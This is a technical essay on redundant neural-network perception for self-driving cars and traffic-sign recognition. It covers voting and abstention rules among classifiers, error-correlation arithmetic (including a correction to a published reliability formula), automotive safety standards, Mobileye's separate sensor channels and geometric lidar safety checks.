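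Altered inputs may be more effective against deliberate attacks. An attacker often changes the pixels only just enough to cause a wrong decision, so a small shift or blur can reverse that decision. CORDIS lists a 2025 paper by the Barcelona group on using image transformations against such attacks. But an attacker who knows which alterations the system uses can search for an image that causes a wrong decision under all of them.

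## Three traffic-sign classifiers and a voter: when to outvote and when to abstain

Networks with different architectures miss different objects, but they also disagree more often, so a redundant system needs a rule for conflicting answers. It can follow the majority or abstain. Combining networks this way is called multi-version machine learning, which is N-version programming with trained networks instead of written programs. In *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2025) compared systems of one, two and three networks on traffic signs and found that two networks were more reliable than three.

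### How much the three networks' errors overlap

Wen and colleagues trained three well-known image classifiers, AlexNet, ResNet50 and LeNet, on the same photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. AlexNet misclassified 4.0% of the 12,630 test images, LeNet 7.0% and ResNet50 7.9%, an average error rate p of 6.3%.

To measure how far two networks share errors, the researchers divide the number of images that both get wrong by the larger of the two networks' error counts:

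α = (images both get wrong) / (larger error count)

The average over the three pairs is 0.37. The preprint by Wen and colleagues gave 0.444, but both versions print the same reliability figures, and only 0.37 reproduces them.

For two equally accurate networks, α is the probability that one is wrong when the other is. The error correlation is then (α − p)/(1 − p), where p is their shared error rate, or about 0.33 here. For unequal networks, α understates the overlap. AlexNet was wrong on 504 images and ResNet50 on 998, so α would be only 0.51 even if ResNet50 had been wrong on all 504 of the images AlexNet got wrong.

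### Voting rules and restarts

The voter's rule depends on how many networks are running. With three, it needs two matching answers. With two, it needs both to match and otherwise skips the decision. With one, it accepts that network's answer.

The study also covers hardware faults and attacks. A network starts out healthy, may become compromised (still running, but less accurate), and may then stop responding. To simulate a compromised network, Wen and colleagues replaced one weight in each classifier with a random value, which raised the average error rate from 6.3% to 24%. They assumed that a healthy network takes about 25 minutes on average to become compromised, and that a compromised one takes about 25 minutes on average to stop responding.

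The system always restarts a network that has stopped. A compromised network is harder to notice because it still gives answers, so the researchers also tried restarting one randomly chosen network every five minutes, even if nothing seemed wrong. A restart takes half a second and reloads the network from a safe copy. This undoes a flipped bit or an attacker's changes, but does not fix mispredictions.

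The table gives the published reliabilities, averaged over the time that the networks spend healthy, compromised or stopped.

| System | Without periodic restarts | With periodic restarts |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| Two networks | 0.944 | 0.967 |
| Three networks | 0.903 | 0.953 |

Two networks are more reliable than three in this study because it defines reliability as the probability of not giving a wrong answer, so a skipped decision counts as a success. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the result would not hold where skipping is unsafe.

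### An error in the three-network figure

The published reliability for three healthy networks is 0.9886, which means the majority is wrong on 1.1% of images. That error rate is impossible given the stated overlaps between the networks' errors.

The number of images that at least two networks misclassify is smallest if the shared errors all fall on the same images. Suppose all three networks are wrong on the same n images and no pair shares any other errors. LeNet was wrong on 881 images, so the three overlaps are n/998, n/998 and n/881. They average 0.37 when n is about 354, or 2.8% of the test images. With the same average, spreading the shared errors as widely as possible would raise the figure to 8.7%. The preprint's overlap of 0.444 would raise the minimum from 2.8% to 3.4%.

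The mistake appears to be in a formula. Early in the paper, Wen and colleagues give the probability that at least two of three networks are wrong as

F = 3αp(1 − α) + α²p

The first term covers exactly two wrong networks and the second covers all three. With α = 0.37 and p = 0.063, F is 5.3%, well within the possible range. But the formula they later use for three healthy networks is

F = [3αp(1 − α) + α²]p

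which multiplies the first term by p twice. This gives 1.137%. By coincidence, three independent networks would give almost exactly the same figure, 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 1.137%, so the result looks as if the networks shared no more errors than chance would produce.

The same slip affects the figure for three compromised networks, as the published values suggest even without the algebra.

| State of the three networks | Published reliability | With the first formula |
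|---|---|---|
| Three healthy | 0.989 | 0.947 |
| Two healthy, one compromised | 0.882 | 0.882 |
| One healthy, two compromised | 0.816 | 0.816 |
| Three compromised | 0.927 | 0.799 |

According to the published column, damaging the last healthy network would make the system considerably more reliable. With the first formula, reliability falls at every step.

The paper's definition of failure does not explain the low figure, because it counts any two wrong answers as a failure, and the formula ignores which signs the networks chose. In practice, two networks can both be wrong but choose different signs, in which case the voter finds no majority and gives no wrong answer. If this happened on at least 60% of the images that two or more networks misclassify, a failure rate of 1.1% would be possible. Only a count of the voter's actual outputs on the test images would show how often it was wrong.

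The correction lowers the figure for three networks, which strengthens the finding that two are better. The published figure for three networks without periodic restarts, 0.903, is almost exactly the average of the four published values in the table. The corrected average is 0.861, barely above the 0.848 of a single network.

### What a skipped decision costs

The formulas also give the share of decisions each system skips. The table below is for healthy networks and assumes, as the paper does, that when networks are wrong together, they give the same wrong answer. The last row covers a rule the paper mentions but does not evaluate.

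| System | Right | Skipped | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 93.7% | – | 6.3% |
| Two, both must agree | 89.7% | 7.9% | 2.3% |
| Three, majority | 94.7% | – | 5.3% |
| Three, all must agree | 87.3% | 11.9% | 0.9% |

If skips count as successes, three networks that must all agree do better than two (99.1% against 97.7%). The two-network system's advantage therefore comes from its ability to abstain rather than from having fewer networks. If skips count as failures, two networks do worse than one. With compromised networks included and no periodic restarts, the two-network system gives the right answer about 75% of the time, compared with 85% for a single network.

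Most real cases fall between these extremes. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and an abstention carries a penalty of c. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) describes Chow's rule, which is to answer only when confidence is high enough, as the optimal strategy when the penalties for errors and abstentions are known. Here, the system should answer only if its probability of being wrong is less than c.

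When two equally accurate networks disagree about a sign and one of them is right, picking either has a 50% chance of being wrong. Skipping is therefore better than relying on a single network if c, the harm of a skip divided by the harm of a wrong answer, is below 0.5. A third network could break the tie, but because one of the first two is wrong on this image, the third is wrong too with probability α under the paper's assumptions. Two networks that may skip are therefore better than a majority of three only if c is below 0.37.

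For a moving car, c depends on the sign and on how long the skipping lasts. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres a second. At 30 frames a second, it moves half a metre during one skipped frame, which hardly matters if the voter can decide on the next frame. But networks that disagree about a faded sign in one frame will probably disagree in the next. If they disagree for the three seconds that the sign is visible, the car covers 42 metres and passes it without a decision. Keeping the same speed may be harmless if the sign marks a parking area, but not if it is a stop sign.

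Wen and colleagues note that safety-critical systems usually limit the number of skips in a row. They cite *Consensual Resilient Control* (Matovic, Graczyk and colleagues, 2023), which tested redundant controllers on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it. A car likewise needs a fallback, such as slowing down, before it skips too many times in a row.

The preprint by Wen and colleagues also describes a driving-simulator test in which three versions of the object detector YOLOv5 voted on what was ahead. If they did not agree, the car kept its speed and steering. The researchers made faults far more frequent than in the traffic-sign study, with a detector compromised after 8 seconds on average. They drove eight routes five times each. The car collided with another vehicle in 33 of the 40 runs without periodic restarts and in none of the 40 with a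 restart every 3 seconds. On one route, restarting every 5, 7 and 9 seconds led to collisions in one, two and three of five runs, respectively.

These results are good evidence that frequent restarts help against frequent faults, although with no collisions in 40 runs, the true collision rate could still be around 7%. They are weaker evidence about the harm caused by skipping decisions, because they do not separate collisions that followed a skipped decision from those that followed a wrong detection.

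### Unequal networks and unequal mistakes

A majority vote gives a weak network as much influence as a strong one. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, combined AlexNet with two more accurate networks, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, and tested them on half of the same German test images. EfficientNetB0 alone classified 98.13% of them correctly, while the majority vote got 97.88% right. When all three networks disagreed, the researchers used the answer from AlexNet, the least accurate, which probably lowered the majority vote's score slightly.

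They also tried adding up the probabilities the networks gave each sign, with more weight for networks that made fewer dangerous mistakes. Reading a speed limit of 20 as 70 counted ten times as much as a minor confusion, and mistaking a school crossing for a cycle crossing did not count. This raised accuracy to 98.40% and reduced the most dangerous errors from 17 to 11 out of about 6,300 images. The gain is small, but weighting errors by their consequences makes sense, and skips should be weighted the same way. Gao and colleagues list giving no output as a separate hazard, because the car might not respond to an important sign.

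### A cascade that can decline to answer

Aldomà and colleagues used the same 12,630 test images for their chain of networks, which abstains when confidence is low rather than when networks disagree. Each classifier is paired with a second network, the meta-classifier, which estimates the probability that the classifier will get a given image right. If the estimate is above 0.9, the classifier answers. Otherwise the image goes to the next classifier, which was trained only on images that the earlier stages rejected. If none of the three stages answers, the system switches to a fallback, such as slowing the car or pointing a light at the sign.

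The whole cascade was right on 64.1% of images and wrong on 7.9%, whereas its first classifier was wrong on 37.5% when forced to answer every image. When allowed to abstain, the first stage alone was right on 52.7%, wrong on 5.5%, and deferred 41.7%. Nearly all the reduction in errors therefore comes from the first meta-classifier. The added networks let the cascade answer more images but also increase the number of wrong answers.

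| Stage | Images answered | Right | Wrong | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7,358 | 6,658 | 700 | 9.5% |
| Second | 1,309 | 1,148 | 161 | 12.3% |
| Third | 430 | 288 | 142 | 33.0% |

By Chow's rule, the second stage is worth having if a rejection is more than about an eighth as bad as a wrong answer, but the third stage is worth having only if a rejection is more than one-third as bad. If the fallback is safe and causes little disruption, the system would do better to stop after two stages, or even one.

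The first meta-classifier held back 85% of the images that the first classifier would have got wrong. It also held back 16% of those the classifier would have got right, which is a moderate loss. But unlike a voter, the cascade does not pass an image to the other classifiers when the first stage answers with high confidence, so they could not contradict its 700 confident wrong answers.

The classifiers were also very small and much less accurate than those of Wen and colleagues. AlexNet alone misclassified 4.0% of the same images, about half the cascade's error rate, without rejecting any. Aldomà and colleagues point out that their method works with any classifier, but a designer would gain far more from replacing these networks than from adding stages. It is not yet known whether a cascade of accurate networks could detect its few remaining errors equally well.

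### Voting on lists of objects

A traffic-sign classifier always gives one of 43 labels, so counting votes is simple. An object detector returns a list of any length, so the voter must first match boxes that refer to the same object. A missing box may mean either that the road there was empty or that the detector missed someone.

Requiring agreement on the whole list would cause frequent skipping. If two detectors agree on each object 95% of the time and their disagreements are independent, they agree on all ten objects in a street only 60% of the time. The criterion for a match also matters. An earlier simulator study, *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems* (Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, 2024), required boxes to have an intersection over union above 0.8, which is much stricter than the usual 0.5.

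Nagao and Machida therefore score each object separately. For every image, they list all the real objects and all the false detections. They measure coverage, the share of this list that at least one detector gets right, and certainty, the share that every detector gets right.

Suppose a street contains a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both detectors find the person, only one finds the bicycle, neither finds the dog, and one reports a litter bin as a pedestrian. Counting the litter bin, there are four entries to score. The dog is the only entry both detectors get wrong, so coverage is 3/4. The person is the only entry both get right, so certainty is 1/4. Any voting rule must score between these two values, because it cannot recover an object that both detectors missed and will not discard one that both found.

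They calculated both measures for all 21 pairs and 35 groups of three from their seven detectors, using 2,000 simulated images. They then compared three voting rules. The affirmative rule keeps an object that any detector reports, the consensus rule requires at least half of the detectors, and the unanimous rule requires all of them. They scored the results using mean average precision (mAP), a standard measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed objects and false detections.

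The table shows the results under the consensus rule for increasing numbers of either different detectors on one camera or cameras with the same detector.

| Channels | Coverage, added detectors | mAP, added detectors | Coverage, added cameras | mAP, added cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.522 | 0.806 | 0.522 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.580 | 0.845 | 0.436 |
| 3 | 0.932 | 0.560 | 0.867 | 0.402 |
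| 4 | 0.950 | 0.609 | 0.886 | 0.394 |
| 5 | 0.956 | 0.559 | 0.903 | 0.374 |

Coverage rises with every added detector, but the mAP of the voted result goes up and down. This is probably in part because the rule requires votes from at least half of the detectors, which means one of two, two of three, two of four and three of five. The rule is more lenient when the number of detectors is even, so it keeps more of the objects that only some detectors find.

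Adding cameras made the voted result steadily worse. The researchers scored every camera against the objects visible from the centre camera, but an object seen from 30 or 60 centimetres to the side appears in a different place in the image or behind something else. A voter that compares raw image positions may count one car as two. Converting the bounding boxes to positions on the road before voting might avoid this, but requires estimating each object's distance.

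The best single detector, RetinaNet, had an mAP of 0.588. Under the consensus rule, the best of the 35 groups of three reached only 0.571. As with the traffic signs, two weaker channels can outvote a strong one. The best group under the affirmative rule scored 0.593, slightly higher than RetinaNet.

Nagao and Machida suggest using coverage and certainty to choose a voting rule before building the voter. Across the 35 groups, coverage correlated with mAP at 0.72 under the affirmative rule and 0.61 under the consensus rule, while certainty correlated with mAP only under the unanimous rule, at 0.47. They therefore recommend the affirmative or consensus rule for groups with high coverage and the unanimous rule for groups with high certainty. This is a reasonable starting point, but in their results the unanimous rule scored below the affirmative rule for every group of three, including the groups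 with the highest certainty.

They also advise choosing a third detector that has low certainty with each of the first two, because such a detector is less likely to repeat their errors. In their example, this raised coverage from 0.929 to 0.947, compared with 0.941 for an alternative. But certainty also falls when a detector is inaccurate, so an engineer who followed only this advice could choose a poor one.

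Mean average precision also counts missed pedestrians and false detections of pedestrians as ordinary errors, but a car should not treat them that way. If only one of three detectors reports a person ahead, the consensus rule discards the detection and the car drives on as if the road were clear. A safer voter could abstain on that object alone, and the car could slow down until the detectors agree while still acting on everything else in the list.

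## Pairing a neural network with a different kind of channel: vehicle architectures and safety standards

The voting systems for traffic signs and street scenes combined neural networks that all used camera images. A designer can instead pair a network with a channel that uses a different sensor, or with one simple enough to analyse by ordinary engineering methods. Safety standards relax the requirements on each channel if the designer can show that the two are sufficiently independent.

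### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262, the main automotive safety standard, gives each safety requirement a level from A to D, with D the strictest. A designer may split a level D requirement between two elements if each can meet it alone. Both elements can then follow the rules for level B, or one can follow C and the other A. The designer can also develop one element to level D and the other under ordinary quality management, with no safety level.

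The split is valid only if the elements are sufficiently independent. A dependent-failure analysis looks for common-cause failures and for cascading failures, in which a fault in one element makes the other fail. Two perception channels that share a power supply have a common cause of failure. A failure cascades if one channel crashes and floods a shared data link with messages, so that the other cannot send its results.

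Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) apply these rules to trained networks in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*. In their simplest design, a conventional monitor takes on the original safety level and the network needs none. They also consider using three or more networks with different inputs, or with different models, training data and development teams. ISO 26262 requires no further measures against three or more independent faults that occur together, and Morikawa and Matsubara suggest that wrong outputs from three networks might count as such faults. The networks would have to fail independently, which is doubtful because ten kinds of classifier misread the same 1,156 pixels of an aerial image. They also accept that each network may still need protection at the original safety level.

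IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has a number for common causes of hardware failure. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a channel's failures that hit both channels at once. If each channel fails with probability p, both fail with probability of about

βp + (1 − β)²p²

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the probability that both channels fail is about 0.00005, a 20-fold gain over one channel, compared with 1,000-fold if the channels failed independently. The gain cannot exceed 1/β, so for rare failures β limits a redundant system in the same way as the error correlation ρ. Engineers estimate β from a checklist of hardware features such as physical separation, which doesn't cover how often two networks misread the same scene.

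Newer documents deal with learned components directly. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 unchanged. It recommends combining redundancy with diversity, which can come from different teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware, sensors or types of AI. It also describes using a conventional function to keep a network's output within safe limits, but warns that simple limits can restrict the network so much that it is no longer worth having.

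Its advice on independence is weaker. It describes independently trained models as "unlikely to produce erroneous results for the same test cases", which contradicts nearly every measurement of separately trained networks. It also suggests using simulation to show that redundant networks have no common-cause failures. A simulation can find such failures, but it can rule them out only in the scenes it contains, and its designers may have overlooked the same rare scenes as the people who collected the training data.

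ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI in the safety-related systems of mass-produced road vehicles. Its draft includes a clause with examples of architectural measures. TS 22440, a more detailed successor to TR 5469, is in preparation. The proposal for its second part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard an AI system. The third part gives examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed in April 2026.

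### Mobileye's two views of the road

Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar, which measure distance with radio waves and laser pulses. Its production design combines the two systems.

Mobileye's *True Redundancy* argues that most systems with several sensors are not redundant. If a camera recognises some things and a radar others, and the software merges their data into one model of the surroundings, losing either sensor leaves a gap in that model. Mobileye requires each channel to detect everything relevant and build a complete model by itself. Amnon Shashua, the company's chief executive, adds that the car can therefore keep driving if one channel fails.

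The system should also need less testing. According to Mobileye, a car with one merged model needs hundreds of millions of hours of validation data after every software update, while separate channels need only tens of thousands. Its reasoning is that two channels that fail independently, each once in 10,000 hours, fail together about once in 100 million hours.

In 2017, the company's researchers published a more careful version, with three subsystems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. They did not assume full independence. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability of at most p, any two must miss the same danger with probability of at most cp², where c is a constant. A majority misses a danger only if at least one of the three pairs does, so

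P(missed danger) ≤ 3cp²

The same limit applies to false dangers, or "ghosts", which can make a car brake hard in front of other traffic. The total for both kinds of error is therefore at most 6cp². The researchers' target was one error of either kind in a billion hours. With c = 1, each subsystem may then make each kind of error about once in 77,000 hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 230,000 hours without an error, compared with 3 billion hours for testing the whole system directly.

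The constant c has to be small. Since both channels fail together with probability p² + ρp(1 − p), c is approximately 1 + ρ/p. At one error in 77,000 hours, a correlation ρ of 0.01 makes c about 780, and the limit on the system's error rate rises by the same factor. To keep c below 10, the correlation has to stay below about 0.0001. Measuring such a low correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system, so the case for Mobileye's design depends mainly on how the sensors work.

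### Do the sensors fail in different conditions?

The physical argument is good for cameras and radar. Radar works in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, which seldom cause camera errors. The argument is weaker for cameras and lidar, since fog, heavy rain and snow affect both. The 2017 argument was that their errors would still differ in kind, because a camera tends to miss objects in fog while a lidar reports false ones when its light reflects off droplets.

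Lidar can miss objects in fog too. Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic Redundancy*, point out that fog, smoke and dust absorb laser light, so some pulses never return. Mobileye's second channel would then have to rely on radar. That may be one reason the company has developed a more detailed radar, which can recognise difficult objects such as a stationary vehicle under a bridge, according to aeemobility's *Mobileye*.

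Bad weather that affects both channels makes them more likely to fail together, even if they fail independently within each type of weather. Suppose each channel fails in 0.01% of clear hours and 1% of foggy hours, and one hour in a hundred is foggy. Each channel then fails in about 0.02% of all hours. Both fail in about one hour in a million, 25 times as often as independence would predict, although the correlation between their errors is only about 0.005. The company's researchers replied that a car with impaired sensors would drive slowly enough to make an emergency stop safe. This is reasonable if the system recognises the impairment.

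The channels may also share causes of failure unrelated to physics. If annotators label lidar recordings by looking at the matching camera images, a pedestrian they overlook is missing from both sets of labels. If both channels get lane positions from the same map, roadworks can make both put a car in the wrong lane. A mattress on a motorway may be absent from both sets of training data. Mobileye's *AV safety demands True Redundancy* explains that the company checks each channel's model separately against its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules, which define safe distances and responses. But both checks use the same rules, so a wrong assumption about how hard other cars can brake would affect both.

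Software updates can change how far the channels' failures overlap. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps*, the 2020 project report on autonomous vehicles, describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a neural network that detected attacks on computer networks. Its accuracy on 170,603 test cases rose from 97.7% to 99%, but 784 of the cases it still got wrong, nearly half, were ones it had previously got right. Retraining a camera network may likewise make it miss objects that the lidar channel also misses. The pair might then be less safe, even though tests of each channel alone would show an improvement. The project advises engineers not to assume independence and to use experimental data on failure correlation where possible.

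Mobileye's published comparison gives hours of validation data but no measured correlation between its two channels. Joint error counts for fog, darkness and rare objects, before and after a software update, would be especially useful.

Mobileye no longer relies on failure rates alone. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires a self-driving system to fail no more often than human drivers and to avoid unreasonable risks. The provider must state openly which risks it considers unreasonable. For example, a system that regularly failed to see people in wheelchairs would be unacceptable even if its average failure rate were low.

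### When the two channels disagree

Cameras and lidars often disagree about distance even when both are working correctly, because a camera has to estimate it from a flat image. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres a second approaches a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. A 5-metre difference between the channels' estimates is only 3% of that distance, but a sideways difference of the same size could place the vehicle either in the car's lane, in which case the car has to start braking firmly, or on the verge, in which case the car can drive on. The 2017 design therefore compared the subsystems' judgments of danger instead of exact positions.

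In the *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps* project, ordinary variation caused trouble for a golf cart that measured distance with a lidar and a stereo camera, which estimates depth from two viewpoints. In laboratory tests, the object-detection results and the stereo camera's distances did not always match, especially close up. The cart sometimes judged a stationary object at a safe distance to be too close and braked. After a single brake command, it could not speed up again until it had stopped completely. The researchers proposed waiting for several brake commands in a row before braking.

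Two channels alone cannot protect well against both missed dangers and false alarms. Suppose each channel makes each kind of error once in 10,000 hours, independently of the other. If the car brakes whenever either channel reports a danger, it misses a danger once in 100 million hours but brakes for a false alarm every 5,000 hours. If it brakes only when both channels agree, the figures are reversed.

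A third channel with a majority vote solves this for yes-or-no questions, but Mobileye points out that three systems may propose turning left, turning right and going straight on, leaving no majority. The company instead uses a scheme called Primary, Guardian and Fallback. The primary system plans a path, the guardian judges whether it is acceptable, and the fallback provides another path if the guardian rejects the first. A bad plan reaches the wheels only if two of the three are wrong. Either the guardian accepts a bad primary plan, or the fallback's plan is bad and the primary or the guardian was also wrong. Like a majority vote, the scheme tolerates one wrong part, and it does not require identical plans, but any cause that affects two of the three parts can still defeat it.

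### The case for one fused model

Separate channels discard information. A pedestrian at dusk may be too faint in the camera image and return too few laser pulses for either channel to report a detection, even though the two weak signals together would be sufficient evidence. A single network that receives all the sensor data can combine these signals before it decides.

A simple model gives an idea of how much this could matter. Each sensor produces a normally distributed score with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 when the road is empty or 4 when a pedestrian is present. The two scores vary independently around these means, and the thresholds are set so that the complete system gives a false alarm on 2.3% of empty scenes. If the car reacts when either score exceeds its threshold, it misses 0.18% of pedestrians. If it adds the scores and applies one threshold, it misses 0.013%,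 about 14 times fewer. In the five-view digit experiment, adding scores was also more accurate than majority voting.

The advantage depends on the fused network learning to combine its sensors properly. If the camera was nearly always right in training, the network might learn to rely almost entirely on it and ignore a clear radar signal in an emergency. One faulty sensor can also corrupt the system's only model of the road. Training the network with sensors randomly switched off should make both problems less severe, but the system still has only one set of weights and no second output to compare with the first.

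Mobileye's low figure for the validation hours that separate channels need depends on the channels failing independently. If their errors are even slightly correlated, a fused model might be safer. The fused model's developers would still have to demonstrate this by testing the whole system, whereas Mobileye could supplement its tests with physical arguments about its sensors.

### A learned driver with a geometric check

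Bansal and colleagues pair a learned driving system with a channel that contains no learned components. The main system in their experiments is Apollo, an open-source self-driving program from the Chinese company Baidu. A separate safety layer finds obstacles from the geometry of the lidar returns. It does not need to classify an obstacle as a lorry or a cow, so a lack of training on a particular kind of object cannot cause it to miss one.

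Because the method is simple, Bansal and colleagues can state when it must work. With the lidar in their simulator, the safety layer always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x, both in metres, if

y ≥ 0.037x − 0.034

The back of an ordinary car, 0.75 metres high in their calculation, satisfies this up to about 21 metres away. The approaching car must be able to stop within that distance. With braking at 7.5 metres per second squared, a delay of 0.01 seconds and a margin of 10 centimetres, the highest safe speed is 17.71 metres per second, or 64 km/h. The table applies their formulas to other cases, using a lidar range of 100 metres in clear air and their typical values for how strongly haze and fog weaken the laser.

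| Obstacle and weather | Guaranteed detection distance | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m high, clear | 41 m | 89 km/h |
| 0.75 m high, clear | 21 m | 64 km/h |
| 0.3 m high, clear | 9 m | 41 km/h |
| 0.75 m high, haze | 10 m | 44 km/h |
| 0.75 m high, fog | 1 m | 13 km/h |

The safety layer may detect obstacles further away, but this is not guaranteed. The guarantee also covers only obstacles wider than the gap between neighbouring laser beams. With one commercial lidar, it starts only 6.7 metres from the car, and other sensors have to cover the space closer to the car. In thick fog, the car would therefore depend almost completely on those sensors. Low objects are a more common problem. A person lying on the road may be only 30 centimetres high, and a car travelling at 64 km/h could not stop in the 9 metres over which the safety layer is guaranteed to detect them.

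Bansal and colleagues tested the system by driving a simulated car toward a stationary vehicle at various speeds and from various distances, with 800 runs per configuration. In one configuration, they made the safety layer behave as if Apollo had failed to detect the vehicle. At speeds below the 64 km/h limit, the results were the same as with immediate emergency braking. Some collisions were unavoidable because the stationary vehicle could be as little as 10 metres ahead at the start.

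The experiment supports the braking calculation but provides little evidence about real perception errors, because it used artificial faults and only one kind of obstacle. Both layers also ran on the same computer. The safety layer took up to about 48 milliseconds, longer than the 10 milliseconds assumed in the calculation, but correcting for this lowers the speed limit by only about 1 km/h.

### Which layer decides

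When the safety layer finds an obstacle that Apollo has missed, it brakes if a collision is possible and otherwise only passes on the information. When bad weather weakens the laser, the safety layer limits the car's speed, and if that is not enough, it can send Apollo a request to pull over.

But once Apollo has detected the obstacle, the safety layer does not intervene, even if Apollo is about to hit it. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps into the road, where hitting it may be safer than swerving into other traffic. The safety layer cannot plan a path, so it leaves the decision to Apollo. The design therefore protects against missed obstacles but not against bad decisions about how to respond to them. Mobileye makes the same distinction between perception and driving policy.

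The safety layer can also brake for obstacles that do not exist. The 2017 Mobileye analysis was right to class this as a danger, at least at high speed with another car close behind, although Bansal and colleagues regard it only as a loss of performance. In the simulator, some unnecessary braking improved the results at speeds above the speed limit because the car had already slowed before it reached the real obstacle, but that scenario had no following traffic.

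*Certified Control* proposes a way to intervene less often. A small checker compares the main system's proposed action with the sensor data, and blocks the action only if there is not enough evidence that it is safe. A car that has overlooked an obstacle but is turning away from it can then carry on. Bansal and colleagues point out that the checker has to wait for the main system to finish planning, whereas their safety layer runs alongside it. The checker can also block a safe action if the main system fails to supply the evidence properly.

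### A channel that may be perfect

The geometric check also helps engineers calculate the reliability of the pair. Two complex channels tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so engineers cannot simply multiply their failure probabilities. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) showed in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that multiplication is valid if one channel is simple enough to have a good chance of containing no faults.

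Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, so it probably contains mistakes. A much simpler hard-wired system can also shut down the reactor. In general, A is the complex channel and B is the simple one, and either can bring the system to a safe state. p_A is the probability that A fails when a shutdown is needed, and p_B is the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail in at least one situation.

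The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, because a perfect B always works. Whether B is imperfect was settled when its designers finished it and does not depend on today's emergency. If p_A is known, learning that B has a fault somewhere therefore doesn't change the probability that A fails today. This gives

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

The bound holds even if the channels do not fail independently, because it multiplies the probability that A fails by the probability that B is flawed. Littlewood and Rushby even assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

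In practice, nobody knows p_A or p_B exactly, and one discovery can make both estimates look too low. If A fails a test because its designers misunderstood the requirements, B's designers may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby cover such common causes with an extra probability C that both channels are useless:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

where P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates. They consider C = 0.00001, P_A = 0.001 and P_B = 0.01 plausible, which gives a failure probability of about 0.00002, or one in 50,000. If the assessors could reduce both P_A and P_B to 0.0001, the product would fall to one in 100 million, but the result would still be about one in 100,000 because of C. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, later extended the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, where the assessors' beliefs about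 the two channels may still depend on each other.

The evidence for a low P_B is a simple design, a precise specification and a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification. Testing can support the claim, but a single failure refutes it, and the channel then has to be replaced. Nobody could plausibly make such a claim for a large neural network, so the network can only be channel A, whose failure rate engineers estimate by testing.

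This bound would allow more frequent failures in a car than in a reactor, because a car needs its safety system more often. With the figures above, a reactor that needs one emergency shutdown a year would fail to shut down about once in 50,000 years, while a car that has to brake for an obstacle once an hour would fail to brake about once in 50,000 hours.

The geometric check is also, at best, perfect only for the obstacles its guarantee covers. Suppose the network misses 0.1% of obstacles, the check has a 1% chance of being imperfect, and 5% of obstacles are too low or too far away for the guarantee to cover, so that only the network can detect them. Leaving C aside, the probability of missing an obstacle is then 0.05 × 0.001 + 0.95 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 0.00006, six times the probability with full coverage. If the network misses 1% of the obstacles outside the guarantee because they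 are hard for it too, the probability rises to about 0.0005.

The way a system chooses between its channels can also prevent a good monitor from helping. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the aircraft used the one it rated as healthier, but that computer's commands never reached the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel level and could give a warning, but the aircraft used its warnings only if both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers may have wanted to avoid false warnings. The safety layer beside Apollo could fail in a similar way, because it gives up control as soon as the more complex system reports the obstacle.

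### Comparing the designs

The table compares the designs on the points that matter most for a redundant system.

| | Camera and radar–lidar channels | One fused model | Learned driver with a geometric check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared causes of failure | Weather, labels, maps, rare scenes | One set of weights for everything | Lidar faults, if both use the lidar; wrong safety requirements |
| Agreement without a fault | Distances and boxes differ, so the comparison needs tolerances | No second result to compare | Compares only whether an obstacle is there |
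| False interventions | Frequent if either channel can brake alone | Depend on one threshold | Lidar ghosts can cause emergency braking |
| Evidence needed | Tests of each channel and a case for very low correlation | Tests of the whole system | Proof of the check, and tests of the driver outside its limits |

The geometric check has the best-supported guarantee, but only for obstacles within its range and only if the car keeps to the speed limit that this range implies. Mobileye's second channel can cover much more, including what other road users are doing, but its independence is much harder to establish. A combined design could use a fused network to drive the car, since it makes the best use of weak signals, and a geometric check to detect obstacles the network misses. The check should then have its own lidar, because a dirty or misaligned shared sensor could cause errors in both.
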